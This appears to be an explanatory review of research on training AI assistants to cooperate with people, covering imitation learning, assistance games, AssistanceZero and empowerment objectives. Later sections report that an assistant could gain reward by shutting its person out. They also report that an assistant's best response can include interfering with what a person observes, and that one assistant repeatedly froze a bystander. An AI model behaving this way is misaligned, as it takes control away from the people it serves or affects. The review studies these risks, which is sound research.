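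In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm in a similar way. One person assembled a small chair while another steered the arm to hand over screwdrivers and bolts. After training on 100 of these demonstrations, the better of two models completed every step in all ten test runs with a person who wasn't in the recordings.

Copying the helper can still fail for four reasons. The helper may have known things the agent can't see, the agent's errors may lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, different pairs may have used different conventions, and nobody in the recordings was responding to the agent.

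### What the helper knew

Suppose the person building the chair starts with the seat 60% of the time and with the back 40% of the time. The human helper always brings the right bolts because they agreed on the order beforehand. An agent that imitates the helper without knowing what they agreed learns to bring the seat bolts 60% of the time and the back bolts 40% of the time. It brings the right bolts only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), which is worse than the 60% it would get by always bringing the seat bolts.

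Robot policies often plan a short series of movements at once, so the helper they imitate can also be responding to something that happens just after the plan starts. In the recordings, the helper waits until the person reaches out, then hands over the tool. A plan that starts just before the person reaches out includes the handover, although nothing visible yet calls for it. Xu and colleagues call this *action leakage* and found that it made the robot offer tools too early.

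A simplified calculation shows how easily the robot can start a handover too early. Suppose the person works for 10 seconds before reaching out. The robot moves in steps of a tenth of a second and carries out eight steps of each plan before making a new one. In the recordings, a plan that starts in the last seven steps of the wait includes some of the handover within its first eight steps. If the model's input were the same throughout the wait, 7% of its plans would make the robot move too early. Over the 12 plans that fit in the wait, the chance of at least one false start would be 1 − 0.93¹² ≈ 58%. Making a new plan every two steps would reduce this chance to about 40%.

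Xu and colleagues also found that replanning more often reduced false starts but did not eliminate them, and they note that it can make the robot's movements less smooth. They instead corrected the robot's plans while it was running, without retraining it. In a study with 16 people, this let the robot follow each plan for longer, and the work went faster and failed less often than with a robot that replanned more often.

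### Mistakes that aren't in the recordings

Suppose an agent trained on recordings of Ben's actions puts a plate on the wrong counter. Ben never did this, so the recordings don't show how to recover. The agent has to guess its next action, and a bad guess can take it further from anything Ben did.

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and always recovers immediately, it wastes an average of one step in a game of 100. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it wastes about 37. In a game of 200 steps, the figures are 2 and 114. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites a theoretical result that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

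DeepMind tried to teach its agents to recover by letting them act during training. It trained a second network to distinguish what the agent saw from what human solvers saw, and rewarded the agent when the network failed. In half of these episodes, the best agent responded to a replay of a real setter's actions. People then watched recordings of different agents and judged whether each agent had done what the setter asked.

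| How the agent trained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning alone | 20% |
| With extra training to connect words and images | 37% |
| With rewards for reaching humanlike situations as well | 47% |
| With replays of real setters as well | 57% |

Practice accounts for about 20 of the 37 percentage points gained. The rest came from better perception, so the cloned agent's inability to recover from mistakes was only part of its problem.

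The agents that practised followed instructions better than the cloned agents but were worse at predicting what people did in new recordings. A likely reason is that the prediction test covers only situations that people reached, while an agent also has to handle situations it creates itself. A developer who chose the agent with the lowest cloning loss would therefore have chosen a less helpful one.

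### When different pairs use different conventions

*Coordination Ring*, a kitchen in the Overcooked game, has a circular path where players block each other unless they go the same way round. Suppose half the recorded pairs always went clockwise and the other half always went anticlockwise. A policy trained to imitate all of them, using only the players' current positions, may learn to go each way half the time. With a partner who always goes clockwise, it would choose the right direction four times in a row with probability 1/16.

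A model can also learn only one of two conventions. In the chair task, the weaker of Xu's two models succeeded only when the person assembled the parts in one of the two possible orders, although both orders were equally common in the recordings.

One remedy is for the agent to infer its partner's strategy. In *Co-GAIL*, Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated human and a robot together from recordings of human pairs. The simulated human learned to produce varied strategies, and the robot learned to estimate the strategy and assist. This method outperformed the alternatives on three tasks, both in simulation and with a real person.

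In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead gave the agent more varied examples to learn from. They recorded 36 people moving objects together in a simulated world with walls, narrow passages and items too heavy for one player. They then replaced the partner's movements in one recording with those from another, but only where the agent's start and end positions matched. Random changes would often have made the two players' actions incompatible. Their agent also predicts the results of possible actions before choosing one. It outperformed earlier methods with both artificial and human partners.

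Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, used language to separate different ways of playing. Their method, MIMIC, has three parts:

1. A model that understands images and text watches several recordings and describes what is distinctive about each player, such as putting speed before precision.
2. A cloned policy learns to predict actions from both the situation and the description.
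3. Another network learns to generate a description from recent images. During play, it produces a new one at intervals, for example every 100 steps.

The agent keeps the same description between updates, which could help it stick to one way of playing instead of mixing several. The researchers tested MIMIC in Overcooked with a simulated human partner built from recordings of people.

| Kitchen | Plain cloning | MIMIC | MIMIC using the partner's description |
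|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 | 151.8 | 148.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 | 121.0 | 128.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 | 227.0 |

The gain was largest in Cramped Room, where players easily get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, where they need to agree on a direction, the gain was only 8 points, or about 16 when the agent used a description of its partner's behaviour. This makes sense if knowing what the partner is doing matters more in that layout than playing consistently.

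The descriptions may not account for all of the improvement. On a robot-arm task without a partner, replacing the descriptions with random numbers still worked better than plain cloning, though worse than MIMIC.

Trivedi and colleagues also compare MIMIC with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play with the simulated human. They list its scores as about 155–160 in Cramped Room and 145–150 in Coordination Ring, both higher than MIMIC's, but only 125–130 in Asymmetric Advantages, far below even plain cloning. An agent trained for this partner shouldn't do so much worse, and the figures come from an earlier paper, so the conditions probably differed. The comparison between MIMIC and plain cloning is more reliable, but it doesn't show how either would do with real people.

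### When the partner responds to the agent

Recordings of two people working together show how a human helper responds to a partner. An agent trained on them may make different mistakes than a human helper would, and people may respond to it differently. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, give the hypothetical example of Alice, a team leader whose AI assistant keeps assigning work unfairly, so her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints. If this rarely happens with human assistants, the training data may never show that the assistant should then ask about those constraints.

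DeepMind collected the missing kind of data in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). People gave instructions to an agent trained by imitation, and in some sessions a second person took control when it was failing, then handed control back. Raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. They made about 5.1 million marks.

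The team trained a network to give each moment a score, *U*. If a rater had marked progress between two moments, the later one should score higher, and if the rater had marked a mistake, it should score lower. The agent then trained on a mixture of behavior cloning and reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step of

*U*(next moment) − *U*(current moment).

For example, picking up the right object would earn reward, and dropping it would lose some. In live sessions, people judged the new agent successful 89% of the time, which was 92–93% of the success rate for human solvers. The new agent was also judged successful significantly more often than the agent trained by cloning alone.

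More cloning probably wouldn't have achieved this. On the task of putting one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. In a separate test on difficult instructions, the agent trained with reinforcement learning also beat a cloned agent more than twice its size.

The team repeated the process on the task of building towers, collecting new sessions with the improved agent. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports success rates of 28% for cloning, 57% after one round of feedback and 72% after two, compared with 61% for people. According to the summary, imitation gives every moment equal weight, while a reward lets the agent concentrate on the moments that determine success.

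Even so, the agent had little chance to learn how people respond to it. During reinforcement learning, its partner was a recording of a human setter, which couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes. The setters also told the agent what to do, so its success doesn't show that it could work out for itself which part of a task to take on.

### Imitate, then commit

Copying people for a whole interaction requires a huge amount of data, because the right action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Çelikok and colleagues propose copying people only at the start. In their model, two players repeatedly choose from the same *N* actions for *T* rounds. Each player has a private *type*, representing how they prefer to do the task. The agent has records of *K* earlier games between members of a population, including the players' types. It then plays with a new member whose type it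 doesn't know.

The method relies on two assumptions about the population:

- *Consistency* means that people adapt to any partner. With high probability, no single action would have earned a person more than a small amount ε extra per round if they had used it throughout.
- *Compatibility* means that any two members soon learn to cooperate. Within the first *m* rounds, they very probably average within ε of an efficient equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing alone and no other equilibrium is better for both.

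The agent imitates the population for *m* rounds, during which its partner should reveal their preferences as they would to another person. It then uses how often each combination of actions occurred to calculate a fixed mix of actions for the remaining rounds. A consistent partner will learn to respond well to this mix, so the agent no longer needs to imitate anyone.

The guarantee concerns how far the *partner* falls short of what they would earn in an efficient equilibrium, taking the one that is worst for them. If δ is the small probability that either assumption fails, the expected shortfall is at most

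2δ + *d*(*K*) + (2(*T* − *m*)/*T* + 1)ε,

where *d*(*K*) is the cost of imperfect imitation. It is the smaller of *m* and

*N*²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ × (number of types) × *m*² × log *K* / *K*.

The paper defines the shortfall as a total over all rounds, but the bound seems to apply to the average per round, since ε is an average.

The exponent contains *m*, not *T*. With two actions and two types, reducing *d*(*K*) to 0.1 takes about 600,000 recorded games if the agent imitates for three rounds, but about 220 billion if it imitates for ten. These figures come from an upper bound, so a real agent might need far less data, but they still show why it helps to stop imitating early.

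Both assumptions are necessary. Without compatibility, the population might have settled on a bad way of working together, and the recordings would show nothing better. Without consistency, a partner might respond to one wrong action by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game, so the agent would have to imitate people perfectly throughout.

Consistency may be too much to expect of people in some tasks. After the first *m* rounds, the agent's mix stays fixed and the partner has to do all the adapting. In the crank experiments, people didn't take the complementary role when a robot replayed a fixed pattern of force. People might do better in a game with clear choices and many rounds, but Çelikok and colleagues prove their result mathematically and don't test it on people.

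## Does an assistant trained to respond to people help more than one trained to imitate them?

An agent can practise with a simulated person and learn whatever earns the two of them the most reward, instead of copying a human helper. In the most direct comparison so far, an assistant trained this way built about a quarter of a house for its partner, while two assistants trained by imitation built almost nothing. However, the one that imitated a human helper had only nine games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation itself was the problem.

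### Making coffee without wanting it

A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could work out that she wants coffee by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from a person's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. But as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot shouldn't then want coffee for itself. It should always aim to get the person what she wants, and watching her should change only its beliefs about what that is.

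They also argue that the person shouldn't act as if the robot weren't there. In their example, she makes two items in total, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, then on her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot takes this to mean that she mainly wants paperclips, it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8, but 50 of each would be worth 50.

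She does better to make one of each. She loses 0.04 this way, but a robot that assumes she chooses what she likes best will infer that she values the two equally and make 50 of each. A good demonstration can therefore differ from the best way to do the task alone.

### What is an assistance game?

An *assistance game* describes this relationship formally. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, such as the possible arrangements of blocks on a building site
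- a set of actions *a* for the assistant and *b* for the person
- goal parameters θ, which describe what the person wants and which only she can see
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ), which both players receive
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- probabilities for the starting state and goal, and for how each pair of actions changes the state.

The person's policy π_H(*b* | *s*, θ) can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy π_A(*a* | *h*) can't, so it depends instead on the history *h*, which contains everything that both players have done so far. The score for a pair of policies is the expected total reward,

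*J*(π_H, π_A) = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *bₜ*; θ)], summed over the steps *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant policy with the highest *J* is by definition a best response to it. In the best possible pair of policies, each policy must also be a best response to the other, because otherwise one player could change policy and raise the score for both. But two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best possible pair, as the example of the two coin-tossing taxis showed.

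Complementing the person often earns more reward, though the definition doesn't require it. Suppose each correct block earns 1 point and γ is 0.95. The person is about to place block A and will place block B ten steps later. If the assistant also goes for A, the pair earns 1 + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.6. If it places B straight away, they earn 2. When a task needs both players on the same job, matching the person earns more.

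### How AssistanceZero works

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions, and the two can't talk. The site is only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to consider one at a time. The researchers tested their assistants on houses not used in training.

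Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose 1 for each incorrect change. Some useful jobs, such as digging out a foundation after the person has marked its outline, require little knowledge of the goal, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network with memory, which reads the history and produces four outputs:

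1. a probability for each action the assistant could take
2. an estimate of the reward still to come
3. the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
4. a probability for each action the person might take next.

The assistant uses these outputs to try out possible futures before it acts, in a procedure called *tree search*. One simulated future goes as follows:

1. The search chooses an action for the assistant.
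2. It draws an action for the person from the fourth output.
3. It works out where the blocks would end up and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses that the third output considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, where it uses the second output to estimate the remaining reward.
5. It uses the total to update the estimated value of each action along the way.

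In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* · π(*a* | *h*) · √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*)).

*Q* is the average reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, π is the action's probability in the first output, and *c* controls how much the search explores. *N*(*h*) is the number of earlier choices at this point, and *N*(*h*, *a*) is the number of those that were this action. The second term therefore favours actions that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

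During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each move. The network then learns to reproduce the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the house and the person's moves. The assistant can't see the house while it plays, but the computer can use it afterwards to correct the network's predictions.

This practice requires a simulated builder. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 games, nine alone and nine with an experienced player helping. A builder trained on these recordings by behavior cloning was much slower than real people, so the researchers added a search for rewarding moves that stays close to what people do. The resulting builder had finished 75% of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for people.

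### Results with simulated and real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first works like autocomplete in a code editor. It learned to predict a simulated builder's next move without seeing the blueprint, and it acts mostly when it is confident about what the builder will do. For the second, the researchers trained the same network further on the human helper's moves.

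| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated builder 66 actions, or 27%. The assistant built a similar share of the house, which suggests that the builder rarely had to redo the assistant's work.

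The researchers then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the conditions varied, because people get faster at building a house they have built before. On average, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals for the two AI assistants, 1.4 to 2.0 and 2.7 to 3.5, don't overlap. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

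Some of the assistant's actions clearly complemented the person's. In one game, it worked out the structure of a roof from the person's first moves and finished it while the person built another part of the house. In another, it built the walls too high, but when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. This ability to learn from corrections particularly impressed participants.

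### Was imitation the problem?

The autocomplete assistant trained on 10,000 simulated games, but it learned to copy the builder. The fine-tuned assistant learned to copy a helper, which is the right role, but only nine games included one. AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games. The total was about 8.2 million steps, equivalent to more than 5,000 games of the maximum length. None of the assistants learned from thousands of games with a human helper.

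The researchers tested 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of the nine games. But nine games can't cover many houses or mistakes, and a cloned agent that strays from the recorded games may not recover.

People also rated the expert human above AssistanceZero, so a good enough copy of that human would presumably have been rated above it too. This is a reason to blame the fine-tuned assistant's failure to learn from the expert's example, rather than imitation itself.

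AssistanceZero also depends on a kind of imitation, because its first output learns to copy the search's choices. In a test with a different simulated builder, the researchers turned off the search and let the assistant act on this output alone. It built 27.3% of the house this way and 27.0% with the search. A network can evidently become a useful helper by copying, given millions of examples of good help in situations it got into itself.

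Training an assistant to respond to a partner isn't enough either. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with the same builder as in the test without search. That builder needed 200 actions when working alone.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 191 | 7.2% |
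| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO assistant trained for about 4.9 million steps, so a lack of experience probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy reward. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly and loses points, so it most easily learns to build nothing. The reward also varies with the builder's moves, which the assistant controls only indirectly.

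AssistanceZero separates the two problems by learning to predict the house and then planning with that prediction. It needs memory to do this because the person's past moves are its only evidence about the house. In a smaller test, a version without memory made no net progress, scoring −0.6%.

### Assistants that work through conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a language model as an assistance game in which the assistant has to decide whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask a question first.

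Suppose someone asks for a hot drink, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they want coffee and a 40% chance that they want tea. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for time and annoyance. Making coffee straight away is worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. But if the person can swap a wrong drink for the right one, and swapping subtracts only 0.1, making coffee straight away is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so it's better not to ask.

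REVOIR has a language model suggest what the user might want and simulate the user's answers. On a set of household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It needed no training, so an assistant can also respond to a person by reasoning about them during the task. The users in these tests were language models, though they differed from the model REVOIR used to simulate them.

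Training an assistant with a simulated user does not always improve it for real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and the other had been fine-tuned on what real users wrote. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original model, winning 50.6% of comparisons, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

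The first assistant had learned to earn more reward from its training partner, but this improvement didn't carry over to people. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-playing model, since such models tend to be more predictable and cooperative than real users. In a separate automated test, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and wasn't significant for mathematics or coding, where success depends less on the exchange with the user.

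So training an assistant to respond to people can itself depend on simulated users that imitate real ones. The Minecraft results also suggest this. Assistants did worst when they trained with builders that only maximized reward, and best with builders that also drew on recordings of people.

### Could an assistant take over the person's part?

To get PPO to train an assistant that helped at all, Laidlaw and colleagues changed the reward to count only the assistant's own building actions. This removed the noise that the builder's moves added to the reward, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting.

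Suppose a wall needs ten more blocks and each player can place one per step. With γ at 0.95, the total rewards are as follows.

| What happens | Reward for the pair | Reward for the assistant's own blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Each places five blocks | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| The assistant blocks the person's way and places all ten | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With the shared reward, the assistant does better by working with the person because they finish sooner, but with the changed reward it does much better by shutting the person out. The researchers present this as a risk and don't report that it happened. Their best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

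A shared reward removes this incentive, but it doesn't guarantee that the person keeps a part in the work. The Minecraft reward counts correct blocks, no matter who places them. If an assistant knew the whole blueprint and could build faster than the person, it would have no reason to leave the enjoyable parts to someone who likes building. To give it one, the reward would have to include the person's enjoyment, which the assistant would have to infer.

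*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant's best response to a person can include interfering with what they observe, even when the assistant has the right reward. For instance, if someone makes more mistakes when they have complete information, the assistant might suppress some of it to make the decision easier. It might also interfere to learn the person's preferences from how they choose. The paper proves that this second incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can communicate their preferences directly.

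*Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that a small percentage of real interactions with AI assistants involve severe disempowerment, but so many people use assistants that thousands of potentially disempowering interactions occur every day. It warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens people's control in the long run.

### Training an assistant to increase a person's influence

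Another approach is to reward the assistant for increasing how much the person's actions affect what happens. The usual measure is *empowerment*. In its original form, it is the most information that someone's actions could carry about the future state. Recent work mostly uses *effective empowerment*, which measures the information carried by the actions the person actually tends to take:

*I*(*b*; *s*⁺ | *s*) = E[log₂ (P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *b*) / P(*s*⁺ | *s*))],

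where *b* is the person's action, *s* is the current state and *s*⁺ is a future one.

Suppose someone stands between two doors and is equally likely to try either. If both are unlocked, her choice determines which room she enters, so it carries log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit of information about where she ends up. If both are locked, she stays in the corridor either way, and her choice carries 0 bits. An assistant can therefore increase her empowerment by unlocking the doors, without knowing which room she wants.

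In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained agents to empower a partner in Overcooked, using a behavior-cloned model of a person as the partner. In Cramped Room, the empowering agent and its partner scored 91, compared with 69 for an agent that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred the person's reward. Because the reward-inferring agent did worse than random, it is a weak example of goal inference, and I wouldn't take this result as evidence that empowerment would beat AssistanceZero.

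The agent's behaviour in another kitchen shows how empowering a partner can differ from doing the most useful job. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it was following its partner's lead to increase the effect of the partner's actions. An agent designed to make soup as soon as possible might have filled the nearly full pot instead.

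They prove that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward, but only under assumptions that include goals spread evenly over all possible outcomes. Real goals aren't spread so evenly, and people often choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places. An assistant that only tried to keep their options open would work against them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly argues that the measure isn't clearly connected to whether people can reach their goals. It also objects that the measure doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning or include a way to combine the interests of several people.

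### Copying up to the next decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) combined empowerment with imitation in a coding assistant called Empower. It learns to continue a program as its author did, but only until the next piece of text becomes hard to predict. The assistant fills in the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer.

During training, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text and multiplies the probabilities together. The training example ends before the product falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.50, the running product is 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and then stop.

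For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on the same programs but cut the examples at a fixed or random length. This is a better test of what to imitate than the Minecraft comparison, because the assistants differed mainly in where they learned to stop. With a language model as the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation, or nearly three times as high.

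The evidence from real programmers is less direct, because the study with them didn't compare Empower with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. Eighteen people tried both Empower and an untrained model whose suggestions had a maximum length, and 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. But Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 of them, compared with 21 from the other model. People may have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less with text they didn't want.

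### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's influence can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. They trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if it left the bystander with less influence than an assistant acting at random did.

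| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when increasing the user's empowerment | Disempowered the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives had similar effects when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but not when it could freeze the bystander for three steps. In the grids where freezing did the most damage, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. If this is right, it did better because of how the researchers calculated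 the user's empowerment, not because of any concern for the bystander.

These results are the closest evidence here for the danger Laidlaw and colleagues describe, although the person who lost control wasn't the one the assistant was helping. In both cases, the assistant's reward doesn't account for someone's ability to act, so the assistant loses no reward by taking that ability away.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the empowerment of both people. Of the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and because both people's empowerment had equal weight, the assistant no longer prioritized its user.

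## Is a copy of human play more useful as a teammate or as a training partner?

A developer can use a clone of human play as a teammate for people, or as a stand-in for a person while training another agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared the two uses. When paired with a simulated person, an agent that had trained with the clone was a better teammate than the clone itself. Later results from the card game Hanabi mostly agree, but none of these experiments paired the clone with real people.

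### The test kitchen

For the comparison, Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, the simplified version of the video game Overcooked that several of the studies above also used. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens create different problems:

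- In *Cramped Room* and on the circular path of *Coordination Ring*, the cooks easily block each other.
- In *Asymmetric Advantages*, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup.
- In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- In *Counter Circuit*, it is faster to pass onions across a counter than to carry them around it.

Practice against copies of itself can make an agent very strong at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this may not work for cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but it gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes a mistake. Overestimating the other player is therefore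 harmful only in the cooperative game.

### Comparing the agents in simulation

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and randomly divided them into two sets. They trained one clone on each set. The first was available for training other agents, and the second served as the simulated person in the tests. They then compared three main kinds of agent:

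- The *self-play agent* practised with copies of itself.
- The *clone* chose its moves as the recorded people had.
- The *best-response agent* learned by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible with the clone as its partner. It started in self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

The clones needed a hand-designed description of the kitchen, with features such as the distance to the nearest onion, and a rule that made them take a random action if they were stuck in one place for three steps. With this help, most of them did about as well in pairs as average people in the first three kitchens, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

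The self-play agent scored very well with a copy of itself and far worse with the simulated person. The best-response agent scored highest with the simulated person, and the clone mostly scored between the two. An agent trained with a population of other AI agents had much the same trouble as the self-play agent.

Pairing the clone with the simulated person is close to policy copying, but the cooks' different positions can still lead them to different jobs. The best-response agent could also learn which job was worth most given the clone's habits. However, the test favoured both agents that used human data, because their test partner was another clone and probably resembled the first one more than a real person would.

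### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The best-response agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

The clone wasn't one of the three agents, so Carroll and colleagues argue indirectly that the best-response agent would have beaten it. In some kitchens, a person and the best-response agent scored significantly more than two people did, and an agent trained by imitation usually can't do better than the people it imitates. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on comparing the new games with earlier recordings of human pairs, whereas a direct test would have been easy to interpret.

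The agents' behaviour suggests why training with a clone helped. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, while people used both. If a person was filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to collect soup from the top one. The best-response agent used either pot, depending on the situation, so it could do useful work whichever one the person chose.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually acted as if traffic would go one way for a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The best-response agent kept to the shorter route when taking a dish to the pot, even with a person in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these as informal observations and don't count how often each behaviour occurred.

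Training with a clone didn't always produce a fair division of labour. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the best-response agent let the clone do most of the hard work. Carroll and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning, which worked poorly from that position.

The best-response agent's lead was also smaller with people than in simulation, probably in part because people adapted to the self-play agent, which the simulated person couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of its way.

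Another possible explanation for the whole result is that clones behave more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues don't rule this out, but they think it's unlikely, partly because training with a population should also have made an agent more robust and didn't help.

### What if the clone is a poor copy?

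Carroll and colleagues also tested an agent that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when it had the simulated person's exact policy, but got stuck in loops when it used the other clone's policy instead.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) showed in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way. They wanted one clone that could work in any of about 10¹³ small kitchens, which ruled out the hand-designed description. Their data came from a simulated person, with settings partly based on real play, who played one game in each of 40 kitchens. Half of the games were used for training. The clone never delivered a soup when paired with itself, and the best response to the clone did worse with the simulated person than a self-play agent did.

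The usual measure of a clone's quality didn't reveal the problem. The game runs so fast that people wait on about 55% of steps, so a model that always predicted waiting would be right more than half the time and never cook anything. The failed clone was less extreme, but it still put too much probability on waiting.

Yang and colleagues fixed this by changing the clone's starting point. A neural network normally starts with random settings, which amounts to assuming that people act at random. They started instead with the network of a self-play agent that could already cook well in many kitchens, then trained it to predict the recorded moves. Because the network could already make soup, it only had to learn from the recordings how people differ from an efficient cook.

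The new clones earned rewards much closer to the simulated person's, although their prediction loss hardly changed. Agents trained with them got the highest scores in almost all five test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. These agents also kept out of the simulated person's way, while the self-play agent often forced it to change course. The experiment included no real people, but it gives a reason to check that a clone can do the task before training an agent with it. If the clone can't, assuming that people play like the agent may work better.

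### Hints that mean more than they say

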